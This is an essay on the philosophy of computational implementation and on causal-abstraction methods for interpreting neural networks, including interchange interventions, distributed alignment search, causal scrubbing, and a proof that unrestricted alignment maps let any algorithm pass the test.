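Chalmers's conditions do not distinguish the AND reading of the circuit from the OR reading. The circuit responds reliably to all four pairs of inputs, including pairs that nobody ever tries. Each wire is a separate part, and the labels group states by voltage without any odd combinations. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes nothing physical, so the OR reading meets every condition on causes that the AND reading meets.

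We have much less freedom in interpreting this circuit than the rock, because the circuit's physical behavior rules out all but a few computations. No choice of which voltage counts as 1 on each wire can make it an XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR gives each answer for two of the four pairs of inputs, while this circuit gives one answer for three pairs and the other for one.

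Shagrir has a version of the AND/OR case that is harder to dismiss as a choice of names, because the two readings group the physical states differently. The device outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage in every other case. It is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 along with low, and an OR gate if medium counts as 1 along with high. Shagrir combines this device with a similar one to make a circuit that adds binary digits under one grouping and consists of two OR gates under the other. Engineers could use such parts to build much larger machines that run two different automata at the same time.

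### Function, content and context

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account requires purpose as well as causal structure. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce something. On this account, a mechanism computes if its function is to manipulate states according to a rule, where the rule does not depend on what the states are made of, so gears or marbles could in principle replace voltages. Function here means what a thing is for, as a heart is for pumping blood, although it also makes a noise. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, start from the impression that digital computers compute and rocks do not. Function accounts for the difference, since a rock is not for anything. The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. A calculator that shows 13 for 5 + 7 has miscalculated, whereas on the simple mapping account it has correctly computed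 some other mathematical function.

Purpose is less helpful with the two gates. The circuit's purpose may be to output 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, but that fits either reading. We could also consider the task of the larger machine, but Shagrir doubts that function is what the causal accounts are missing. He suggests they are missing content, meaning what the states represent. Suppose a sensor in a visual system implements two automata at once, and the visual task uses only one of them. If the sensor is moved to an auditory system whose task uses the other, Shagrir thinks we should classify it by that second automaton, even though it hasn't changed physically. Something outside the sensor's physical make-up must therefore determine the classification, and he argues that this is, at least in part, what its states represent. Critics reply that the sensor's surroundings could determine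 the classification without representation, but Shagrir denies this.

Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it. This differs from the simple mapping account in that the states in Rescorla's models already have a meaning before anyone looks at the system. One of his examples is an elevator controller with four buttons and four states, such as "door closed, first floor". To implement it, a system must have a door, travel between two floors, and respond to the buttons as the rules require, so a rock does not implement it. Rescorla says computer scientists can stipulate the meaning where they have left it open. For example, they can stipulate whether a memory location is a fixed place in the hardware or an address whose physical place changes.

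In other work, which Curtis-Trudel cites, Rescorla uses content to distinguish machines with the same causal structure. Such machines may compute different numerical functions because they belong to communities that use different notations. For instance, a machine that prints 10 when given 7 and 1 adds correctly for people who use base eight but not for people who use base ten.

Maley (2022) argues in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that a computer manipulates representations through a mechanism that is sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. If voltages represent the binary digits of 86, changing the voltages in the right way is computing, but painting the circuit red is not. Maley notes that we already know most of our computers compute, because we designed them to, but we need criteria for things like brains.

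Curtis-Trudel thinks none of these conditions has to defeat Putnam's argument. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number until someone says what to count. It may be 52 cards or one pack, and nobody concludes that counting is trivial. In the same way, Curtis-Trudel argues, a rock may implement every automaton, but each under a different labelling. Once we fix the labelling, whether the rock or anything else goes through the right states is an empirical question. Engineers have good reasons for their labels, such as the two stable voltages of modern circuits. For brains, scientists have to find suitable labels using behaviour and what they know of the brain's structure. Labels that yield correct predictions in new situations are better than ones that fit only the past.

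This is a reasonable answer to the objection that computational descriptions are empty, but it may not settle which algorithm a system really runs, because two labellings may both be useful.

Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, suggests that many of these accounts answer different questions. Williams separates the questions of how a formal structure relates to a physical system (implementation), what the system computes (interpretation), and what distinguishes computers from everything else (individuation). Williams argues that triviality can affect the conditions for implementation or for interpretation, and that each problem needs its own answer. On this division, the rock is mainly a problem about implementation and the two gates are a problem about interpretation, so Chalmers could be right about the rock and Shagrir about the gates. Williams regards Piccinini's account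 as the only one that offers a full theory of individuation.

### A learned variable

A trained network is a designed machine, but it is also somewhat like a brain, because its designers labelled the hardware but not the variables that the network learned. For example, nobody has specified what would count as x+1 in the toy network that computes 2x+2, whereas everyone can identify the door of Rescorla's elevator in advance.

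Suppose that network's intermediate unit is h = 4x + 1 and its output is h/2 + 3/2. For the input 3, h is 13 and the output is 8. We can label h as a code for x+1, decoded as (h+3)/4, which gives 4. If we raise the decoded value to 5 by setting h to 17, the output becomes 10, as we would expect if the network doubles x+1. We can also label h as a code for 2x, decoded as (h−1)/2, which gives 6. If we raise that value to 7 by setting h to 15, the output becomes 9, as we would expect if the network adds 2 to 2x.

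| Label for h | Value for input 3 | Raised by one | h becomes | Output | The algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 2x | 6 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |

Both labels work for every input and every change to h, so even a complete set of causal facts fits both algorithms, as it did with the two gates. In a larger network, rival algorithms often differ in which parts affect which others. Causal tests can then rule out some of them, as the circuit's voltages rule out XOR, but they cannot distinguish labels that make the same predictions about every change.

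Chalmers's combinatorial automata raise a different difficulty because they need a separate physical region for each value. Rescorla's remark about memory locations resolves the case of a chip that stores an activation at different addresses on different occasions. A harder case is a network that spreads one variable over many units, each of which also carries part of other variables. If the requirement is applied strictly, such a network would not implement the algorithm. Chalmers allows other ways of dividing a system into parts, and one could describe the activations in new coordinates that do separate the variables. But every extra freedom in choosing coordinates brings back some of the freedom that let the rock count as computing everything.

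Users supply the content of a language model's inputs and outputs, which are words, but nobody supplies it for the activations in between. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that an internal state gets its content from its causal role in the network's algorithm. If so, we have to know the algorithm before we can know the content, so using the content to choose the algorithm would be circular. Shagrir's solution would need an independent way to establish what an activation represents. In the toy network, h could stand for x+1 or 2x even after we fix the meanings of x and the output.

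Maley's criterion is easier to apply. If a direction in activation space represents a variable, later layers should respond to changes along that direction. This would exclude an activation that correlates with the variable but affects nothing. The criterion would not settle what h means, because the output responds to h under either label.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists three conditions for a state to represent something: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network outputs 2(x+1) for every whole number x up to 100 except 13, where it outputs 27 instead of 28. We could say that it implements 2(x+1) but misrepresents x+1 when x is 13. We could also say that it implements "2(x+1), but 27 for 13" without any mistake, and the second description is correct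 on a strict definition of implementation. We need a reason to treat 27 as an error if we are to prefer the first description.

### Whether training gives parts a function

Purpose could provide that reason. On one common view in philosophy, a heart's function is to pump blood because organisms have hearts as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood. Training gives a network a somewhat similar history. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so they have their present values partly because of their effects on the output. If this is a kind of selection, then parts of a network can have functions, and can fail to perform them, even though nobody designed those parts.

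The analogy is imperfect because evolution chooses among many organisms, while gradient descent repeatedly alters one network. Some features of the finished network may also be left over from its random starting weights. These leftovers don't undermine the idea, because a leftover that never affected the error would have no function. A history of selection could therefore help to identify which parts of the network have a function.

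But training cannot give h a meaning in the toy network. If the error is the squared difference between the output and the target, the slope used to update w is 2 × (output − target) × v × x. This slope is the same whether h stands for x+1 or for 2x. Training selects h for its contribution to the output, which is also the same under both labels. At most, h acquires the function of supplying a number that the last layer turns into 2x+2.

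Selection also covers only the examples used in training. If 13 was among them, answering 27 would have led to a correction, so it is reasonable to call 27 an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a similar suggestion, that if a larger system treats an output as wrong and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm may serve as an ideal towards which the network moves. But if 13 never came up in training, 27 is an error only because people wanted 2x+2 for all numbers. And once the network's weights are fixed, it no longer moves towards the ideal.

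So training can plausibly give a part of the network the function of helping to produce certain outputs, but it is doubtful that training can give that part the function of carrying one particular variable when another would work equally well. Even if training could not give internal states any function at all, the machine would still compute on the mechanistic account, because its designers built it to do matrix arithmetic. But the account would not support the further claim that the network computes x+1 as an intermediate step. That claim would have to rest on the causal structure, an independent theory of content, or the purposes of the people who study the network.

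*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes roughly the first of these routes. It defends a causal definition of implementation that doesn't refer to how the system learned, and accepts that some true claims of implementation will explain very little. Learning becomes relevant when we want to predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. For such predictions, the algorithm's variables should correspond to states the network itself uses to handle new cases, and an artificial mapping is unlikely to find them.

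### Explanation without a theory of computers

Richmond doubts that scientists need any of these definitions. Engineers model traffic jams with the equations of fluids without asking whether traffic is literally a fluid, and physicists describe moving bodies with calculus without supposing that the bodies do calculus. Richmond thinks that computational explanations of the brain work the same way and don't depend on whether the brain is a computer. They use computer science's vocabulary of algorithms, levels and resource use because it happens to suit questions about how internal processes turn inputs into outputs.

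Richmond argues that no science accepts a model merely because some mapping exists between it and its target. If that were enough, a model of addition would fit the rock perfectly. A neuroscientist who claimed that her model of memory was correct because the brain had some mapping to it "would be laughed out of the lab meeting". What a model's terms refer to depends on what people already know about the system. For example, a term can refer to the strength of connections between neurons only if those connections play the right causal role in memory.

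Trained networks look like good candidates for this approach. Richmond expects computational explanations to work best for systems that design or selection has shaped to produce suitable outputs efficiently, and training shapes networks in much this way. Researchers can also test whether an activation plays a causal role by changing it, which is much harder in a brain. However, they have less background knowledge for judging which mappings are sensible, because they often disagree about how to divide a network's activations into variables.

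Richmond's approach also changes what a researcher can claim. If someone labels h as x+1 after seeing the outputs for 1 to 4, the label could be as uninformative as the labels on Putnam's rock. It becomes informative when it correctly predicts the output for 5, or the effect of setting h to 17. In the toy network, the label 2x would pass the same tests, and for Richmond the choice between the two labels could be a matter of convenience. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs would have to show that there is a fact about this beyond what the tests reveal.

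## Causal abstraction as a test of implementation

Causal tests can rule out some algorithms even if they cannot settle every dispute about labels. Before running a test, researchers must specify which change inside the network counts as a change to the algorithm's variable, and which output would count against the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction provides rules for this. Scientists have also applied the theory to weather patterns and brains, where they ask whether a few large-scale variables can stand in for many small ones. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard use the theory to define implementation.

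### Algorithms as causal models

The main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Two circles followed by two squares should get a yes, and so should a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle, since both pairs are mismatched. Two circles followed by a star and a triangle should get a no. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons so far have not.

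Suppose we code each object as 0 or 1, and write same(a, b) for a gate that gives 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they are not. (Engineers call this gate XNOR, the opposite of XOR.) An obvious algorithm is then:

- B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
- C = same(B₁, B₂)

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer C is 0.

An algorithm can be written as a causal model, which is a pair (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with its possible values. F contains a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, which computes the variable's value from the values of others. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms.

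A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we hold B₂ at 1, for example, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect C, which always equals B₁. We could also change a model in less direct ways, such as turning a gate into an AND gate. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any operation on a model an interventional. Some interventionals act on only part of a variable, such as "set the tens digit to 7", which turns 345 into 375.

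The theory allows a set of interventionals only if they combine in the way hard interventions do. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Setting digits meets both conditions, but flipping a value between 0 and 1 fails the second because flipping again restores the original value.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it takes in a run on another input. A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with an algorithm that adds three numbers, starting with the first two. On the "base" input (1, 3, 5), the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On the "source" input (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9. If we replace the 4 with this 9 and finish the base run, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. Now suppose a network also adds three numbers correctly,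 and we copy one unit's activation from the source run into the base run. If the network then outputs 14, that is evidence that the unit carries the intermediate sum.

### When an algorithm and a network agree

Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and Run(L) the full set of values that L produces. We need two maps. The map τ turns values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

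τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must end at the same values. The algorithm then gives correct answers about what the network does and also about what it would do if someone interfered with it.

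A constructive abstraction is a restricted kind of exact transformation. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own set of network variables, Π_X, and a rule π_X for reading the value of X from that set. The sets cannot overlap, but some network variables may belong to none. If the maps τ and ω that follow from these sets and rules form an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that one can break any constructive abstraction into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values that each group can take.

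This is close to what Chalmers wanted from his combinatorial automata, where each substate has its own region of the physical system. But the definition relates two mathematical models, so applying it to a brain first requires describing the brain as a causal model. For an artificial network, an exact description of this kind is already available.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network with hand-picked weights that implements the same/different algorithm. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output.

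| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| H₁ | max(0, X₁ − X₂) |
| H₂ | max(0, X₂ − X₁) |
| H₃ | max(0, X₃ − X₄) |
| H₄ | max(0, X₄ − X₃) |
| K₁ | max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) |
| K₂ | max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂) |
| K₃ | H₁ + H₂ |
| K₄ | H₃ + H₄ |
| Y | max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) |

An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not. Let p = H₁ + H₂, the distance between X₁ and X₂, and q = H₃ + H₄, the distance between X₃ and X₄. Then Y is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or 0 if that is negative. When each input is 0 or 1, two matched pairs give 0, two mismatched pairs give −1.98, which becomes 0, and one of each gives 0.01.

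The minus signs in the last row are essential because with +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which is the wrong answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write the same weights as −(1 − ε) in a larger version of the network. If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, |p − q| would be enough and the network would not need K₃ and K₄. These units help when objects have other codes. For example, in (0, 1, 0, 3) both pairs are mismatched but |p − q| is 2, and subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the total below zero. The correction fails only when one distance is more than 199 times the other.

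We match the algorithm to the network by pairing each A with the corresponding X, B₁ with the units H₁ and H₂, B₂ with H₃ and H₄, and C with Y. The K units correspond to nothing in the algorithm. B₁ is 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ depends on H₃ and H₄ in the same way.

| Run | H₁ to H₄ | K₁ to K₄ | Y | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
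| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) with H₁ and H₂ from (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the base input (1, 1, 1, 0) has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, while the source input (0, 1, 0, 0) has B₁ = 0. Copying B₁ from source to base makes both variables 0, so the algorithm gives same(0, 0) = 1. The network also outputs 1, although it outputs 0 on both original inputs.

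The 16 possible inputs give 256 ways to choose a base and a source, but we don't have to try them all. The K units depend on H₁ and H₂ only through their sum, which is 0 for a matched pair and 1 for a mismatched one. Copying H₁ and H₂ therefore always has the same effect as copying B₁.

The rule for B₁ is valid only for values that H₁ and H₂ take together on some input. On any real input, at most one of them is above zero. Setting both to 1 would make them equal, so they would be a matched pair under the rule. But their sum would be 2, and with a matched second pair the output would be 0.02, which means "not alike". Interchange interventions stay within this limit because they copy each group's values from an actual run.

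### Variables that share units

A constructive abstraction assigns each unit to at most one variable, and trained networks often don't keep to this. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

- H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂
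- H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

and the output is "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. The algorithm simply stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, then checks that both are 1.

Suppose we guess that H₁ carries V₁. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy H₁ from source to base, the hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The same swap in the algorithm gives V₁ = V₂ = 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". Pairing H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂ therefore fails, even though the network is correct on every ordinary input.

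The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the first layer has rotated the inputs by 20°, which spreads each variable over both hidden units. If we rotate the hidden values back, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). We can then copy the source's first coordinate into the base, which gives (1, 1), and rotate again to get the hidden values 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

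A rotation of this kind is a translation, meaning a reversible map that describes the same system with different variables. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. One therefore chooses new coordinates first and then groups them.

Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's principle of "No computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They first proposed this in August 2025 as a necessary condition, so failing it rules out that a network implements the algorithm, but passing it is not enough to establish that it does. A later version of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the condition sufficient as well, "relative to a suitable class" of translations, but does not specify which class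 is suitable.

### A circuit that finds the answer in one step

The choice of class matters for a rival circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*. It solves the same/different task as follows:

- D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike and 0 if they are not
- C = D₂

D₂ is a single gate that computes the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies its output. D₁ compares the first pair, but nothing in the circuit uses the result. M* has no variable for the second pair.

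We can nevertheless translate M* into the original algorithm by setting B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂). If we know whether the first pair matches and whether the pairs are alike, we can work out whether the second pair matches. The translation is reversible, because D₂ = same(B₁, B₂).

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. If we change B₁ to 0, the algorithm gives 1, but setting only D₁ to 0 leaves the network's answer at 0. To change B₁ without changing B₂, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also set D₂ to same(0, 0) = 1. The network's answer then becomes 1, which matches the algorithm.

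To hold B₁ at 0 for every input, we would have to rewire the circuit by setting D₁ to the constant 0 and replacing D₂ with a new gate that gives 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. To hold B₁ at 1, we would instead replace D₂ with same(A₃, A₄). These operations combine as the theory requires, so M* satisfies the definition if we allow all translations.

Intuitively, M* does not seem to really run the algorithm. The algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results, but M* has no step that combines two comparisons. The person intervening does that step when they work out what D₂ should be. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise this intuition, but they attribute it to what we expect of a good explanation and are inclined to accept that M* implements the algorithm.

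One could instead exclude M* by allowing only linear translations, which include rotations. Here we treat the 0s and 1s as ordinary numbers. If a linear map gave B₁ and B₂ separate coordinates, D₂ would be the sum of one part that depends only on B₁'s coordinate and another that depends only on B₂'s. The algorithm requires D₂ to be 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, so D₂ must add up to 2 over the two equal cases and 0 over the two unequal ones. But both totals contain the same four parts, so they would have to be equal. No linear map can therefore meet the algorithm's requirements, and whether M* implements the algorithm depends on which translations we accept.

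### Distributed alignment search

In the 20° example, we could find the right rotation by looking at the weights. For a trained network one has to search for it. Even without rotations, a layer of 16 units allows about 43 million ways to assign each unit to B₁, to B₂ or to neither. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced this search with gradient descent in a method called distributed alignment search, or DAS. It works like this:

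1. Choose an algorithm with intermediate variables, and a layer of the network that might carry them.
2. Decide how many coordinates each variable gets. The remaining coordinates hold everything else.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R of the layer's activations.
4. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the coordinates for one variable from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish the base run.
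5. Make the same change in the algorithm. If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, adjust R to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights alone.
6. Repeat with many inputs, then score the final rotation on further interventions.

As a formula, step 4 replaces the base activations h_b with

R⁻¹(P·R·h_s + (I − P)·R·h_b)

where h_s is the source activations, P keeps the coordinates for the chosen variable and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the opposite.

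Step 2 takes some trial and error, because nobody knows in advance how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version, Boundless DAS, that learns how many coordinates to use for each variable along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source value to copy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method more generally, with any reversible map in place of R.

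The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the fraction of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

As an example of how to read the score, the table gives the small network's results for B₁ over all 256 combinations of base and source, without rotation.

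| Units paired with B₁ | Correct outputs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₂ | 256 | 100% |
| H₁ alone | 176 | 69% |
| H₃ and H₄ | 128 | 50% |

H₃ and H₄ have nothing to do with the first pair, but aligning them with B₁ still yields 50%, because a yes-or-no output is right half the time by chance. An IIA of 69% is therefore only 19 points above chance. H₁ alone carries some relevant information, because it detects one of the two ways the first pair can be mismatched. The network has perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs in all three rows.

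An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Some earlier work on approximate abstraction instead reports the worst disagreement between the network and the algorithm. A network that disagrees with the algorithm on a single rare input would score almost perfectly on average but badly on this measure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, since some uses, such as safety, may require a perfect match on certain inputs.

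The same error signal can also train the network itself. In interchange intervention training, the researcher chooses in advance which units should carry which variable, then adjusts the weights until the interventions succeed. A high score after this training therefore reflects a structure that the researcher imposed. DAS is supposed to find a structure that was already there, so it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the mapping between variables and activations.

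### What DAS found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the same/different task without giving it any information about the algorithm. Some psychologists had argued that neural networks could not generalise properly on such tasks, which seemed to need a symbolic procedure. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. The researchers wanted to know whether it did this by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results.

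No way of assigning whole neurons to B₁ and B₂ gave a perfect match, but IIA reached 100% when DAS rotated the activations of a hidden layer. Copying the coordinates for B₁ from one run to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. A rotation was enough to separate the two comparisons, even though the network did not give each one its own units as the hand-built network does.

A perfect score does not show that the network has already made the comparisons at that layer, because a layer that only copies the four inputs can also get one. If we treat the first two copies as B₁ and replace them with copies from a source input, the rest of the network receives a different first pair and gives the right answer for that pair. IIA is therefore 100%, although the network has not compared anything yet.

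Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a case like this in a language model. They fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence implied another, using pairs that differed in only one word. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for whether the differing word in the first sentence implied the one in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS again reached 100%. But the coordinates for this variable could be divided into one part for each word. The model was storing the two words separately and had not necessarily computed how they were related.

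The coordinates for B₁ and B₂ in the same/different network did not divide in this way. They encoded whether a pair matched, but not which objects were in it. This check makes the result much stronger because it rules out the copying layer. An IIA of 100% shows only that certain coordinates contain the information needed for B₁ and that the network uses it, so we also need to know what else those coordinates contain.

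### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a related method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that should leave the network's performance about the same if the explanation is right. The researcher first states which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part depends on. A program then replaces each part's activations with activations from another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. It replaces the activations of parts that the explanation leaves out with activations from random inputs.

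In the hand-built network, the explanation might be that H₁ and H₂ matter only for whether the first pair matches. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), these units are 1 and 0. We can replace them with 0 and 1, their values for an input starting (0, 1), because that pair is mismatched too. The sum H₁ + H₂ is still 1, and the output stays the same.

DAS usually changes the value of a variable and checks for a particular new output, while causal scrubbing keeps the value and checks that the network still performs as well. Scrubbing tests what an explanation leaves out more strictly, because it randomises those parts. But an explanation can pass because it rules out too little. If H₁ and H₂ are said to depend on every detail of the input, the only equivalent input is the original one, so scrubbing changes nothing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat both methods as forms of causal abstraction.

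### The linear representation hypothesis

DAS searches only for rotations, so it assumes that each variable has its own direction or linear subspace in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode variables this way. Researchers have relied on it in studies of many topics, including arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and factual recall.

The main argument for assuming a linear code is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums. If a variable lies along a direction, the next layer can recover it with one weighted sum, so a linear code simplifies the network's computation as well as the researcher's analysis. It is therefore reasonable to look for linear codes first, but the argument doesn't rule out other codes.

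Some small networks store variables in a way that no rotation can separate. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by a direction and its position in the list by a size, an arrangement the researchers compared to the layers of an onion. If a and b are the directions for the symbols A and B, the list AB might be a + 0.1b and the list BA might be b + 0.1a. When both positions hold A, they share a single direction, so no rotation gives each position its own coordinates. The positions are more like the digits of a number. We can change the tens digit of 345 without changing the others, but we need to know the current digit to add the right amount.

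The evidence from another small model, which learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, is less clear. Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the colour of the piece on each square and concluded that the model encoded the state of the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. The same gate that relates M* to the original algorithm converts between the two descriptions, since a piece belongs to the player about to move exactly when its colour matches that player's. A code may therefore be linear for one set of variables and non-linear for another that contains the same information.

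Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a large language model that has a non-linear code. Engels and colleagues (2025) found features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, but these still lie in flat subspaces. The lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence for linear codes than it seems, because most researchers have used methods that could find only linear codes.

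Restricting the search to linear maps excludes M*, but it does not always leave a single algorithm. In the toy network with h = 4x + 1, both x + 1 and 2x are linear in h, so the restriction rules out neither label. It can also exclude too much, as it does with the onion codes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer to leave the restriction out of the theory. They would allow any reversible map, linear or not, that divides a network into parts with separate mechanisms, and use experiments to decide which divisions are useful.

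## The proof that an unrestricted test accepts every algorithm

If researchers may re-describe a layer's activations with any reversible map, they can make almost any network pass the test for almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They call these maps alignment maps, and the rotation in DAS is one example. They then trained flexible maps to see how much of the problem shows up in practice. Some of these maps reached perfect scores on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

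### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network for every interchange intervention. The copied values must come from runs on possible inputs, though those runs may themselves contain interchange interventions. DAS uses interventions of this kind. The theorem does not limit how complicated the map may be.

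| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one after another | True of text and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number |
| Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random starting weights, ignoring rounding; other networks can violate it |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output, without a tie | Can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but rarely seems to |
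| The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and a spare unit in every layer | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm |
| The network solves the task | Usually true, since few people look for an algorithm in a network that fails |

The second assumption is the easiest to violate. In the hand-built same/different network, for example, H₁ and H₂ are both 0 whether the first pair is two 0s or two 1s, so the hidden layers don't record which object came first. An algorithm that stores the first object until the last step therefore fails the test on this network, however flexible the map is. The same is true of any algorithm that needs information after the network has discarded it.

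Trained networks may discard less information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained same/different network and found no two with the same activations. They repeated this ten times with the same result. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two inputs was about 0.0003 when the inputs agreed on both comparisons, and 0.015 when they disagreed on at least one. The network had kept the details of the objects, but only as tiny differences in its activations.

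The proof treats activations as real numbers and packs a complete record of the input into a single coordinate. Computers round activations, however, and a 16-bit coordinate can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs. Several coordinates together could distinguish far more, so rounding probably weakens the theorem without removing the problem.

### A lookup table that passes the test

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if two bits are the same. The first unit in its hidden layer already holds the result of the comparison. It is 1 if the bits match and −1 if they differ, and the network answers "yes" when it is positive. The second unit has a different value for each input, but it does not affect the output.

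We want to test an algorithm that stores the first bit as V and then compares V with b. This looks like a poor description of the hidden layer, since the comparison is over by then. But we can choose new coordinates, p and q, as follows:

| Input (a, b) | Activations | New coordinates (p, q) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1, 0.2 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 0.3 | 3, 3 | 1 |
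| 1, 1 | 1, 0.4 | 4, 4 | 1 |

The map assigns each input a different number and stores that number in both coordinates. Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself, so we can determine V from p alone.

An interchange intervention on V copies p from the source to the base. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), the new coordinates become (1, 2). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm would compare V = 0 with b = 1 and answer "no". We therefore pick activations that make the network answer "no" and that no other combination uses, such as (−1, 0.5).

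We can fill in the rest of the table in the same way:

| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |

In the four entries where the base and source are the same, the network gives its own answer, which is why we assume that the network solves the task. We chose the activations for the other 12 entries, so all 16 interventions succeed and IIA is 100%.

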